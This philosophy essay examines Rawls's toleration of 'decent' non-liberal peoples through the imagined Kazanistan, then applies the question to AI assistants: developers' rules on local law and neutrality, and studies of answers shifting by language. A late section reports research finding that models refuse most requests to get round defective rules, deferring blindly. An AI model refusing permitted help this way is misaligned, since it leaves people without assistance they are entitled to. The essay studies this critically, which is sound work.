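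Most of the undemocratic governments in these studies are also nothing like Kazanistan. They include military juntas and one-party states that consulted nobody. None of the studies was designed to compare governments that met Rawls's criteria with those that did not, and too few may have met them for a comparison. Average results for dictatorships are therefore weak evidence of how a government with a working consultation hierarchy would behave. They also do not show that hierarchical regimes are always or nearly always oppressive, which is the test Rawls set.

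The findings make it less likely that a decent people would stay decent for several generations. But if one existed, the findings alone would not be a reason to deny it equal standing. If most restaurants of a certain kind fail their inspections, a health inspector should visit them more often, but she should not close one that passes. Similarly, liberal governments could recognise Kazanistan and still watch its prisons closely.

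If the facts satisfied Rawls's test, liberals would have a strong argument for democracy everywhere, but they would still have to decide how to act on it. *Against Democratic Interventionism* (2015) reports that even Blake, who wants liberal governments to promote democracy abroad, lists eight practical reasons to hesitate before using coercion to do so.

The evidence also supports democracy more clearly than it supports liberalism. The public's power to remove a government seems to restrain it, and a country can hold fair elections and still have an official religion. Herr argues in *Democracy in Decent Nonliberal Nations* that democracy in decent non-liberal nations is feasible and morally justifiable, whereas many Western theorists think that democracy without liberal values is bound to oppress minorities. Kazanistan might therefore give every adult a vote, and gain whatever protection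 against torture and arbitrary arrest elections bring, while still reserving its high courts for Muslims. The lawyer would be safer than before and could vote to change the rule, but she would need a great many Muslims to vote with her.

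## Which principles liberal peoples would agree to

A critic who thinks Kazanistan treats its Christians unjustly cannot say that it breaks any of Rawls's eight principles. Thomas Pogge, Charles Beitz and Tan therefore criticize the principles themselves, doubting that liberal peoples would have agreed to them.

### An agreement among liberals

In Rawls's procedure, representatives of liberal peoples agree on principles before decent peoples are represented. Tan explains that Rawls uses this order to show that liberals have not tailored their principles to suit non-liberal governments. But if only liberals take part, it is odd that they promise one another so little. Pogge, quoted by Tan, wrote in 1994 that in the lecture version it was "quite unclear" why liberal delegates would leave out freedom of speech, democratic rights and equal liberty of conscience. Their own constitutions protect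 all of these. If the delegates included these rights, decent peoples would be disqualified for the same reason as outlaw states.

Rawls says little about why liberal peoples would not choose other principles. In his domestic theory, the parties compare his principles with rivals such as utilitarianism, which tells a society to maximise total or average welfare. The representatives of peoples, by contrast, consider only the eight principles and, Rawls says, "see no reason to depart from them".

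Rawls claims that liberal peoples would see no reason to depart from his principles. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, calls this a "bald assurance" and offers some reasons to depart from them. Poor peoples find it harder to maintain a well-ordered regime, and their officials may gain more from serving rich foreign companies than from serving their own people. A representative who does not know how rich her people is would therefore want economic rules that help poorer peoples grow faster. This is a good objection to Rawls's claim, but Kazanistan, his imagined decent people, could accept such rules, so the objection gives liberals no reason to demand equal liberty.

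Rawls gives the representatives of liberal peoples no alternatives to his eight principles, but he lets them debate how to interpret them, so they still have a choice to make about human rights. One principle says that peoples are to honour human rights. The representatives could take this to mean Rawls's short list, or a fuller list that adds free speech, equal liberty of conscience and equal political rights. Rawls therefore needs to explain why they would prefer the short list.

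### Who begs the question

Rawls and his critics accuse each other of assuming what needs to be proved. Rawls says his critics take for granted that only liberal societies are acceptable.

Some critics can fairly be accused of assuming from the start that only liberal societies deserve good standing. An example is someone who argues that liberal peoples protect free speech at home and must therefore demand it of everyone, without explaining why the one requires the other. But a critic who explains why the representatives of liberal peoples would want the fuller list of rights reaches that view as a conclusion, and her argument isn't faulty just because some governments would dislike the conclusion.

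Tan makes the accusation against Rawls instead. He takes Rawls to mean that liberal peoples, knowing that non-liberal peoples exist, would worry that a fuller list of principles would disrespect those peoples. But liberals are supposed to use the principles to decide which societies to tolerate. If their representatives choose the principles to avoid offending decent peoples, they have already decided that question. Tan reports that Beitz similarly suspects Rawls of giving too much weight to a "pre-theoretical" idea of toleration, one that Rawls holds before he has a theory of justice between peoples to support it.

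Rawls does assume something of the kind, and admits it. He writes of other acceptable ways of ordering a society, "if such as there are, as I assume". This assumption need not be a mistake. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls treats firm moral convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, as provisional fixed points that any theory has to fit.

The conviction that Kazanistan deserves equal standing is much less firm than those convictions. Many liberals do not share it, and it fits awkwardly with the conviction about religious intolerance, since Kazanistan keeps Christians off its high courts because of their religion. Beitz and Tan are therefore right to object wherever Rawls defends the short list by appealing to what decent peoples deserve. Their charge would fail if liberals had another reason to prefer the short list. In the same discussion, Rawls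 suggests that they do, because their representatives want their own peoples to remain equal and independent. Two of his defenders have tried to build on this reason.

### Trustees for their own people

In *Rawls* (2007), Samuel Freeman compares the representatives to trustees or legal guardians. A trustee managing a child's inheritance might care about a neighbor's child but must not spend the inheritance on that child. Similarly, liberal citizens may care about justice in Kazanistan, but their representative considers only what her own people needs to keep its institutions just.

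Tan reports how Freeman derives the short list from this. A trustee would want every people to honour basic human rights, because governments that murder or enslave their subjects often become dangerous to other countries. She would have no such reason to object to a religious test for judges in a peaceful country. Freeman also denies that the eight principles could be a bargain in which liberals stop demanding liberal rights abroad and decent peoples stop demanding a share of liberal wealth. He says liberals would choose the same principles in a world that contained only liberal peoples.

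This argument does not depend on what decent peoples deserve, so it does not beg the question. But a concern for security may support more principles than the short list contains. Rawls holds that constitutional democracies do not go to war with one another, and he attributes this to their internal institutions. A cautious trustee who believed him would have some reason to want every people to be democratic. Rawls could reply that decent peoples are peaceful by definition. The trustee would still want to know how long they were likely to stay peaceful, and nobody can tell her, because no real society seems to fit the definition. On the other hand, she might fear that demanding democracy everywhere would cause more conflicts than it prevented.

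A concern for security also does not justify everything Rawls wants. If sanctions failed, he would allow intervention against his imagined slave society even though it leaves its neighbours alone, and Freeman's trustees would have little reason to agree to that. Rawls writes that liberal peoples limit what governments may do at home because of "their concern for human rights", which sounds like concern for the slaves. If the representatives may care about slaves in another country, they may presumably care to some degree about the Christian lawyer who can never become a high judge.

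Freeman would answer that her case is far less serious than a slave's, because she can still live and work as a member of her society. This is true and a good reason to respond differently to the two wrongs, but it does not explain why liberal peoples would leave the lesser wrong out of their principles altogether.

### Rights that liberal peoples already have

Pietro Maffettone, in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, asks what liberal peoples would gain from the fuller list. Their representatives know that they speak for liberal peoples, whose constitutions already protect free speech and equal votes, so there seems to be no point in promising these again. Maffettone rejects the suggestion that a second promise would make the rights safer by letting other peoples hold a liberal government to the agreement if it began to close newspapers. He argues that this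 confuses two parts of Rawls's theory. In the first part, which Rawls calls ideal theory, he chooses principles for peoples that all comply with justice, and he deals with failures afterwards.

This reply would count equally against the short list. Rawls says that the principles about human rights and conduct in war are superfluous in a society of well-ordered peoples, but he includes both. If liberal representatives may promise not to keep slaves, even though none of their peoples would keep them, they may also promise to allow free speech.

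Maffettone has a better argument, about what liberal peoples would lose. He thinks the critics assume, without saying so, that liberal peoples will write into their international principles whatever they protect at home. Doing so turns a domestic question into an international one. Suppose all liberal peoples accept Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst off, and make it part of the Law of Peoples. If voters in one country later came to prefer another liberal view of fair shares, they could not act on it. Basic liberties raise the same problem, because a country that suffers repeated terrorist attacks might want to restrict speech that indirectly supports the terrorists. Maffettone thinks its own citizens should decide how far to go.

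European countries have some experience of this loss of control. The European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, protects freedom of expression and of conscience, and a protocol to it requires free elections. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners was too sweeping, and in 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. Many of the MPs who voted to keep it objected, much as Maffettone would expect, that foreign judges were deciding a matter for Parliament. Yet Britain did not leave the Convention over the ruling. Liberal peoples can evidently think the extra protection is worth some loss of control. However, the countries that signed in 1950 had just seen several democracies destroyed, and ideal theory sets aside dangers of that kind.

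How much self-determination a people gives up also depends on the right. Liberals disagree about whether prisoners should vote, so an international rule on the subject stops peoples from deciding it for themselves. A people that already believes in equal citizenship would give up almost nothing by promising not to exclude anyone from the courts because of their religion. Maffettone's argument therefore gives a good reason to leave out the difference principle but a poor one to leave out equal access to office. He claims to have shown only that critics must weigh self-determination against liberal rights, not that Rawls strikes the right balance, and critics can weigh the two and still want the fuller list of rights.

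Liberal peoples could also adopt both lists, the fuller one among themselves and the short one with everyone else. Rawls expects peoples to form federations and associations, and nothing he says would rule this out. This arrangement would satisfy someone who thinks liberals must want to guarantee these rights to one another, but it would not satisfy Tan, because Kazanistan would keep its good standing in the wider society of peoples.

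Maffettone expects the objection that only the interests of persons should count, and that citizens in Rawls's domestic theory have no stated interest in their people's self-determination. He answers that the theory imagines a society without neighbours, whose citizens can take self-government for granted, and that they would want to protect it once there were neighbours. That is plausible for Danish voters, who do govern themselves. But it is awkward for the lawyer, because on this account liberals keep the list short to protect their own self-government, and tolerate decent peoples only because those peoples accept the same list. The rule that shields her government from pressure then exists to benefit people in countries like Denmark.

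### Persons behind the veil

Tan grants that Freeman's trustees would choose the short list, and concludes that Rawls has the wrong people choosing. He would replace them with representatives of individuals, in a single original position for the whole world. These representatives would not know which country their clients lived in, so they would want liberal rights to hold everywhere. Tan thinks everyone has an interest in being free to form, follow and revise their own idea of a good life.

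Pogge supports the change by comparing Rawls's domestic and international theories. In the domestic theory, only the interests of individuals count, and a church or a club matters only because individuals care about it. In the international theory, the interests of individuals do not count at all, and Rawls describes its original position as "fair to peoples and not to individual persons". Pogge argues that the wish to include decent peoples cannot explain this difference, because decent governments also claim to care about the good of their members. The representatives could at least count the interests that both liberal and decent governments recognise. This is a strong argument for taking individual poverty into account, but it gives less support to the lawyer's interest in equal access to office, which Kazanistan does not recognise.

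The principles agreed to depend heavily on whom the representatives speak for. An imagined world of ten countries with equal populations illustrates this. Eight of the countries are liberal. The ninth is Kazanistan, where a fifth of the people are not Muslims and so cannot hold high office. The tenth is a decent people that reserves high office for men, which excludes the half of its members who are women.

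Suppose someone has to choose between the lists without knowing her country, sex or religion. She has a 2 per cent chance of being a non-Muslim in Kazanistan (one in ten times one in five) and a 5 per cent chance of being a woman in the tenth country (one in ten times one in two). Under the short list she therefore has a 7 per cent chance of being excluded from high office, which the fuller list would remove if governments obeyed it. But she also has a 13 per cent chance of being a Muslim in Kazanistan or a man in the tenth country, and under the fuller list she would then lose a privilege and perhaps a way of life that she valued.

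In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, people behind the veil of ignorance insist on equal liberty of conscience. Most of them will probably belong to the religious majority, but any of them may turn out to belong to a minority, and they will not risk their liberty. This reasoning suggests that she would choose the fuller list. She need not also favour sanctions, because she might turn out to be a cotton picker in Kazanistan who would lose her wages in a trade embargo.

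| Whom the representative speaks for | What the representative knows | Share of members whom the short list leaves excluded | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A liberal people (Rawls's first agreement) | The people is liberal | 0% | Short list, if Freeman or Maffettone is right |
| A decent people (Rawls's later agreement) | The people is decent | 35% | Short list |
| A people of either kind | Neither its institutions nor its religion | 7% | Short list, because the fuller one might cost the people its standing |
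| One individual (Tan's proposal) | Neither her country nor her sex nor her religion | 7% | Fuller list |

The third row departs from Rawls, who, as Pogge points out, lets the representatives know whether their people is liberal or decent. This knowledge probably does not explain their choice, since representatives who lacked it would also want to be sure that their own people qualified, and so would choose the short list too. In the second row, the representative picks the short list even though more than a third of her people's members face exclusion, because she speaks for the people according to its own idea of the common good. The critics' objection to having representatives of peoples is therefore stronger than their predictions about what such representatives would choose.

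Freeman defends Rawls's decision to begin with peoples by describing how much people depend on their own society. Governments enforce its rules, and hardly anyone can opt out of it. Without some social cooperation, people would have no language, property or family life. Cooperation between peoples is largely voluntary by comparison, and a people can manage with little of it.

This helps to explain why Norwegians owe one another more than they owe Kenyans, but not why Kazanistan should owe the lawyer less than Norway owes a Norwegian, since she cannot opt out of her society's rules either. Freeman himself says that Rawls never stopped believing that every society has a duty to become just by liberal standards. On that reading, Rawls disagrees with Tan only about whether other peoples may make liberal justice a condition of good standing.

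### Terms that others can accept

Rawls appeals to reciprocity to explain why he does not require peoples to be liberal. Fair terms between peoples, he says, are terms that a people sincerely believes other equal peoples might also accept. Accepting them must not mean accepting inferiority. He thinks a decent people could accept the short list of principles on this basis, but not a demand to become liberal.

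A single original position for individuals does start from a liberal view of what people want. A devout judge in Kazanistan may feel no interest in being able to revise his idea of a good life. But Tan does not ask him to think of himself as free and equal. Under the fuller list, the judge could go on deferring to his theologians in everything he did, but he would lose a constitution that gives people of his religion authority over people of other religions.

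It is less clear that the fuller list would put Kazanistan in an inferior position. Kazanistan would lose standing if it refused the list, but every condition of membership lowers the standing of those who fail it, and Rawls sets conditions too. A government that kept slaves could also complain that the Society of Peoples looked down on it. Rawls can reply that slavery is different because both liberal and decent peoples reject it. But he would then be assuming that decent governments should have a say in the terms, which the critics dispute.

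Reciprocity between persons gives a different result. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, published in the same volume as *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls says that citizens who propose terms to one another must think the others could accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not because they are in an inferior political or social position. Kazanistan's religious test fails this requirement because the lawyer has to accept it from such a position. If liberals adopt the short list, they ask her to accept an inferior position so that her government need not feel inferior. Rawls could reply that he is looking for fair terms between peoples, not between her and her compatriots. But she has to live with the outcome, and no one represented her when the terms were chosen.

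## Local norms in AI developers' rules and in AI systems' answers

Rawls looked for terms that liberal and decent peoples could both accept. Companies that sell AI assistants around the world have a similar problem, since the same assistant may answer both a devout Muslim judge and a Christian lawyer. Gabriel (2020) used Rawls's ideas to approach this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

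### Gabriel's proposal

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks which values designers should build into AI systems when people disagree about morality. He thinks they would be wrong to look for the one true moral doctrine and encode it. Even if somebody found it, reasonable pluralism means evidence and argument would not convince everyone, so designers would be imposing it on the rest.

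Gabriel then considers fitting an AI system to the principles of justice of the society that uses it. He cites *The Law of Peoples* for the idea that a non-liberal society might have its own "overlapping consensus", an agreement on principles that different groups support for different reasons. Its members would then live under principles they had endorsed themselves, which he thinks would largely avoid domination. He notes that people already judge AI systems by domestic principles. In the United States, for example, critics faulted parole recommendation software for departing from American ideas of fairness.

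This account is more favorable to non-liberal societies than Rawls's own. Rawls only conjectures that religious minorities would accept a decent people's priorities, and the Christian lawyer in Kazanistan never endorsed the religious test. But Gabriel requires a society's principles to have "the right kind of support", so he could say that Kazanistan's principles lack it. His proposal might then cover very few non-liberal societies.

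Gabriel thinks fitting AI to each society can succeed only up to a point. Some widely supported practices are oppressive, and ruling a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there. Societies with decent but different principles also come into conflict, and AI systems built to serve each of them could make those conflicts worse. Advanced AI may be as hard to divide by country as the internet, which kept much of its original design even where governments tried to adapt it.

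He therefore suggests looking for principles that people everywhere could support, and considers human rights the best candidate. Philosophers have drawn on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions to defend them. But he leaves open which rights to include. He says that widely accepted rights not to be harmed give designers little guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more but have less support.

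Rawls's short list of human rights includes subsistence but not equal access to office. So an AI system could be "aligned with human rights" on his list and not object to the rule in Kazanistan, his imagined decent people, that only Muslims may hold high office. A system aligned with the full Universal Declaration would object, because Article 21 gives everyone equal access to public service.

Later writers have developed and disputed the proposal. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022), Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Gabriel argue that human rights direct researchers' attention away from the machine and towards who is harmed and how. In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling put more weight on procedure, arguing that designers owe a justification to the people an AI system affects and that the right principles are those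 a fair process produces. On this view, designers owe the lawyer herself a justification, whatever her government has agreed to.

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) reject the search for convergence, doubting that rational people would agree on values even with unlimited time and information. They would rather have communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, with many overlapping authorities providing oversight. This approach gives Kazanistan's majority more freedom to apply its own norms than Gabriel's does. It helps the lawyer only if she also belongs to a community with the power to adapt a system, and someone has to decide which communities qualify.

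### Law, neutrality and local values

Suppose the lawyer asks an assistant whether Christians should be allowed to serve on Kazanistan's high courts. If Kazanistan bans criticism of its constitution, an assistant that obeys local law leaves out such criticism. A neutral assistant gives her the arguments on each side without choosing between them. An assistant adapted to local values tells her that judges ought to be Muslims, as most of her neighbours would. Developers often discuss these policies together, but a company can adopt any one without the others.

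In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that they should obey applicable law within limits, including local law where it deploys them locally. If a law requires an assistant to leave something out, the assistant must say so in each response and state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. The lawyer would then at least learn that the answer was incomplete. The assistant must also point out anything that the law makes it add.

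Some limits apply whatever the local law is. OpenAI says it will never let its models facilitate torture, forced labour, persecution or mass surveillance. Most of this overlaps with Rawls's short list of human rights. But OpenAI also rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or for eroding participation in civic life, which could go further than Rawls does.

Kazanistan's ministry of justice might ask a model to shortlist candidates for the high courts. OpenAI tells its models not to discriminate by protected traits when they help people make decisions, "unless legally or contextually required", as with an age restriction on a service. Kazanistan's law requires a religious test, so on a literal reading the model could remove every Christian from the list, but the rule against exclusion seems to forbid this. OpenAI also wants its model to refuse to write "no white people"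 into an advertisement for a flatmate in Brooklyn, but in that example no law demands the exclusion. The document does not settle the harder case of a government that asks for "Muslims only" in an advertisement for judges.

OpenAI's default is that the assistant should stay neutral on contested moral questions, describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It makes an exception for questions about violations of fundamental human rights, such as whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal. Rawls's list of human rights covers both. The examples don't show whether unequal access to office is also serious enough, so it is unclear whether a model should give the lawyer a balanced answer or take a stance.

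OpenAI's example about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, gives some idea of the tone it wants. In its model answer, the assistant says that many people value these councils and that critics say some rulings conflict with national law or international human rights standards. OpenAI rejects an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace them, because it is judgmental and shows no cultural respect. An assistant that described Kazanistan's consultation hierarchy in the same way would report the objection to the religious test without endorsing it.

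These details come from the version of 27 October 2025. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI lists revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. They are mostly about teenagers, though the August revisions also cover matters such as false premises in users' questions. OpenAI mentions other small edits but names no change to the rules on local law.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that AI should respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". It limits this in OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, where adapting to a country may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. Under this rule, an assistant for Kazanistan could greet people in the local manner and use examples from local history, but it could not present the case for Christian judges as weaker to the lawyer than to a student in Oslo.

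The rule has gaps, though. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises that adapting to a country will not override the Spec's binding principles, except for legal compliance. The post omits that exception, although it also mentions leaving out content for legal reasons. A law could therefore change the balance of an answer in a way that local custom could not, provided the user is told.

OpenAI also ranks its principles and calls the lowest rank guidelines, which the promise does not protect. The principle that no topic is off limits is only a guideline. OpenAI's reason for it is that refusing to discuss a divisive subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", and its example is an assistant that evades a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The higher-ranking rules on objectivity and honesty would probably also prevent that evasion, but it is odd that the promise does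 not protect the most relevant principle.

By contrast, the constitution that Anthropic published for its assistant Claude in January 2026 has no section on the laws of particular countries. It lists the rule of law among many values that Claude should weigh, and it describes conscience and professional decency as a backstop in case the law permits something terrible or changes for the worse. That would give Claude a reason to refuse a tyrant, but it would be a reason to refuse Kazanistan's ministry only if the religious test is bad enough.

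Claude must also refuse to help businesses that use it to discriminate illegally against their users. In Germany, an employment agency that used Claude to turn away Christian applicants would normally be breaking the law, so the rule would protect the applicants. Because the Christian lawyer's exclusion is legal, she would have to rely instead on the more general passages about fairness and equality.

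On political and moral disputes, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This reticence applies to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree, and it does not excuse false balance. Anthropic also wants Claude to act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and to avoid flattening the world's diversity. This sounds much like Rawls and raises the same difficulty, since the judge and the lawyer may both be reasonable and still accept different things.

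In its published approach to the Gemini app, Google likewise says the app should give balanced answers on political subjects unless the user asks for a particular side. None of the three companies tells its assistant to adopt the majority's moral views in the country where it is used.

### Assistants made for particular countries

Governments increasingly want their own versions of AI systems, and some want local values built in. OpenAI's programme OpenAI for Countries aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in its first phase. By February 2026 OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum and teaching methods. Estonia is a liberal democracy, so the pilot is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a government that restricted religious equality.

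The United Arab Emirates may be a better test. Semafor reported early in 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, on a version of ChatGPT for the country that might restrict content. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI would have to tell users about omissions the law required.

That protection is weaker when somebody else builds the product. A ministry that pays to use OpenAI's models in its own chatbot is a "developer" in OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's bans on persecution and exclusion still apply, but OpenAI only encourages developers to follow its further commitments about transparency and localisation, and it lets them replace the neutral default with a point of view. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so without saying that it was told to. OpenAI says users can always go to ChatGPT for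 a transparent version, but this is true only where ChatGPT is available.

Saudi Arabia has gone further by building its own model. In August 2025 Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot called Humain Chat and advertised it as grounded in Islamic culture and values. This is close to what Kazanistan's government might want. But the advertising does not show how the chatbot answers a question about religious equality, since Muslims disagree about that too. A chatbot could draw on Islamic sources to defend the religious test or to argue for reform, as the women of Rawls's imagined Kazanistan did.

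Developers in liberal countries also build local values into their models. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released a model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its developers trained it to answer contested questions in line with a "Swiss AI Charter", which draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. Adapting to local values and staying neutral are nearly the same here because neutrality is one of the local values, but in Kazanistan they would differ.

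Chinese law requires AI companies to adapt to local norms. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power. The same article requires them to prevent discrimination by belief, sex and ethnicity, among other grounds. A Chinese company that obeys the law therefore cannot be neutral about the political system, but it has a legal reason to treat Christians and Buddhists alike.

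### How answers change with language and country

Researchers have measured whether models give different answers in different places. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in Chinese and in English, and repeated the experiment 100 times. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When Chinese models answered, they tended to say less and make more mistakes. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist.

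The Chinese models refused more often even when the questions were in English. This suggests that their developers' choices mattered more than the language of their training texts, and it fits a policy of obeying local law. It doesn't show that the models had adopted any view of Chinese politics, because a model that refuses a question takes no position on it. The study also can't always distinguish censorship from ignorance, either of which could explain the mistake about Liu Xiaobo.

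Language made more difference in *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025), in which David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested eight models in English and Mandarin. They gave the models a questionnaire designed to detect authoritarian attitudes and asked poll-style questions about current world leaders. The models generally favoured democratic values and leaders, but their answers about authoritarian leaders were more favourable in Mandarin.

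These answers come closer to adopting a norm, because the researchers asked for the models' own ratings rather than a report of what Chinese people think. But the language of a question is a poor guide to where the person asking it lives. A woman in Taipei who types in Mandarin lives in a democracy, and she would presumably be surprised to get an answer more favorable to autocrats than the one she would get in English.

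In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Keenan Samway and colleagues gave eleven models 1,152 scenarios in eight languages. In each scenario, written with the help of AI, somebody proposes to limit a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The scenarios covered 24 of the Declaration's articles. The models approved of the limits more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian, and more often for economic and social rights than for civil and political ones.

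The Hindi result does not show that the models deferred to Indian norms. India's constitution forbids religious discrimination in public employment, so a model that followed the country's public principles would probably favor the Christian lawyer. The developers' safety training may have had less effect in Hindi, and the study does not compare the models' answers with what Hindi speakers believe. The results also changed when the models wrote freely instead of choosing a point on a scale, and when the researchers altered the instructions.

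Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) compared answers from five versions of OpenAI's GPT with survey results from 107 countries and territories. The ten questions included how important God is in a person's life, whether homosexuality can be justified and whether the person has signed a petition. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country, the answers from GPT-4 and later versions moved closer to the local survey results for 71 to 81 per cent of the countries.

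A model told to answer as an average Jordanian may say that God is very important only because it is describing what Jordanians believe, accurately or not. The answers given when no country is named are better evidence of the norms a model follows by default, and those answers leaned towards the views of liberal societies. By that evidence, Kazanistan's government might be right to complain that a foreign assistant had foreign values.

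Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell give reasons to be careful with all such measurements in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that small changes in how researchers presented a question could alter a model's apparent cultural values more than would be expected of real values. A model's position on some cultural dimensions did not predict its position on others, and telling it to answer from a particular culture's point of view had erratic effects. A single score for how "Saudi" or "Swedish" a model is may therefore reflect the questionnaire as much as the model.

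Researchers could learn more by asking each model, in every language, both whether most people in a country think that judges should belong to the majority religion and whether judges should. A neutral assistant would answer the first question differently for Norway and Kazanistan, because public opinion differs, but would give the same balanced answer to the second. An assistant that had adopted local norms would also change its answer to the second question.

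## Toleration, endorsement and participation by an AI system

Answers that fit a country's norms do not show, on their own, that an AI assistant tolerates those norms. A person tolerates a rule only if she objects to it and holds back for a principled reason. Someone could give the same polite answer about Kazanistan's courts whether she thought the religious test unjust, approved of it, or had never thought about it.

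Endorsement and participation are easier to see from outside than toleration is. Someone endorses a norm by presenting it as correct in their own voice, and participates in it by helping to carry it out. A clerk who hates the religious test but removes Christians' applications participates without endorsing it, while a columnist in Oslo who praises the test endorses it without participating. Rawls never wrote about machines, so applying these terms to AI systems goes beyond his arguments.

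### Who holds the objection

If an AI system is to tolerate a norm, either the system or the company that made it has to object to that norm.

A model's apparent values can change with the way a question is presented. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines when language models follow a culture's norm and when they relax it for an individual. Qwen-3-4B, a small model, chose the answer that followed the culture's norm 96 per cent of the time when it was option A and 76 per cent when it was option B. OLMo-2-7B showed the opposite pattern, choosing it 65 per cent of the time as option A and 98 per cent as option B. Larger models may be steadier.

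An objection is easier to find in the company, because some developers publish the values they want their systems to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values Anthropic intends its assistant to have and write that the document directly shapes the assistant's behaviour. A company with stated values can think Kazanistan's religious test is unjust and decide not to press its objection. If it holds back because it thinks Kazanistan's people should settle the matter, it tolerates the rule. If it keeps quiet to protect a contract with the ministry of justice, it is like the caterer who hid her opinion of private schools from the parents who paid her.

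Deferring to a practice without objecting to it is indifference or obedience, not toleration. A spelling checker that corrects both a decree announcing a religious test and a petition against the test is not tolerant, because it is incapable of objecting to either.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that recent AI models tend to defer to rules even when the rules are defective. They generated 1,290 requests for help in getting round rules set by governments, employers, landlords, faith groups and others. A few of the rules were sound, but most were defective, meaning unjust, absurd, badly applied, imposed by someone without authority, or open to a justified exception. The 18 model configurations they tested refused 75.4 per cent of the requests involving defective rules. The answers engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases, but the models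 usually still declined to help.

Suppose the Christian lawyer asks how to apply for the high court without revealing her religion, and the assistant replies that the rule is unfair but that it cannot help her. The assistant appears to object to the rule and hold back, as a tolerant person would, but a tolerant person also has a reason for leaving this particular rule alone, such as respect for the people who made it. Pattison and colleagues argue that models refuse without regard to whether a rule is defensible, which is how an obedient official behaves.

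### Four requests from one clerk

A hypothetical Christian clerk works in Kazanistan's ministry of justice, where he is allowed to work because the religious test covers only the higher political and judicial offices. He asks an AI assistant what the rule about judges is and whether it is fair. He then asks for help with a petition against the rule, which his congregation wants to send to the body that represents Christians. Later, his supervisor gives him the applications for a vacancy on the high court, and he asks the assistant to remove everyone who is not a Muslim.

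Suppose also that the company behind the assistant thinks the rule is unjust but believes Kazanistan's people should decide whether to keep it. The table classifies three ways of answering each request.

| Request | The answer attributes the norm to Kazanistan | The answer adopts the norm | The assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule | Toleration: it reports a law that the company objects to | Endorsement: "judges ought to be Muslims" | None of these: it leaves a man ignorant of a law that binds him |
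| Say whether it is fair | Toleration: it gives the majority's reasons and the critics' | Endorsement: "yes, it is fair" | Toleration, if the assistant declines such questions about every country |
| Draft the petition | Toleration: it helps a member object by lawful means | Endorsement: it tells him that the rule is right and he should drop the petition | Participation, of a weak kind: it helps to keep the rule from challenge |
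| Screen the applicants | Participation: it removes the Christians and says that the law requires this | Participation and endorsement: it removes them and defends the rule | Toleration: it withholds help without punishing anyone |

An answer can report a rule without saying whose rule it is. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a meat-eater who tells a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. The meat-eater is speaking from his friend's point of view, which he doesn't share. Similarly, if the clerk asks who can apply for the vacancy and the assistant replies that candidates must be Muslims, it is reporting the law without endorsing it.

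When an AI system reports a society's view of whether a rule is fair, it has to mention the members who disagree. An answer that says only that Kazanistan considers the rule fair leaves out the clerk, who lives there and disagrees.

The assistant could also say that the rule is unfair by the standard of equal citizenship. Toleration as Rawls understands it allows this, because he says liberal peoples have a right to raise critical objections. So a company that tells its assistant to give no verdict cannot justify the silence by toleration alone. It might also worry about one product influencing millions of people's politics, but that reason would apply in Germany as well. If the assistant told Germans that the Lutheran party's bill to reserve high office for Lutherans was unjust, but would not judge the same rule in Kazanistan, its silence would favour Kazanistan's government.

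The petition is the easiest case, because a decent people must let its members object. Refusing to help would make the assistant stricter than the government. The case is harder if the congregation also wants to say that the state should have no official religion, since Rawls allows dissent only within the society's idea of the common good. An assistant that agreed to write the petition about judges but not the one about religion would be adopting the government's view of what people may question. If the law prohibited the second petition, the company would have to decide whether to obey, and if it did, it could tell the clerk that the assistant was refusing because of the law.

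The refusals that Pattison and colleagues counted are not evidence that models would refuse to help the clerk. The researchers excluded requests for help with complaints and other lawful challenges because they wanted cases in which the user was asking to break the rule.

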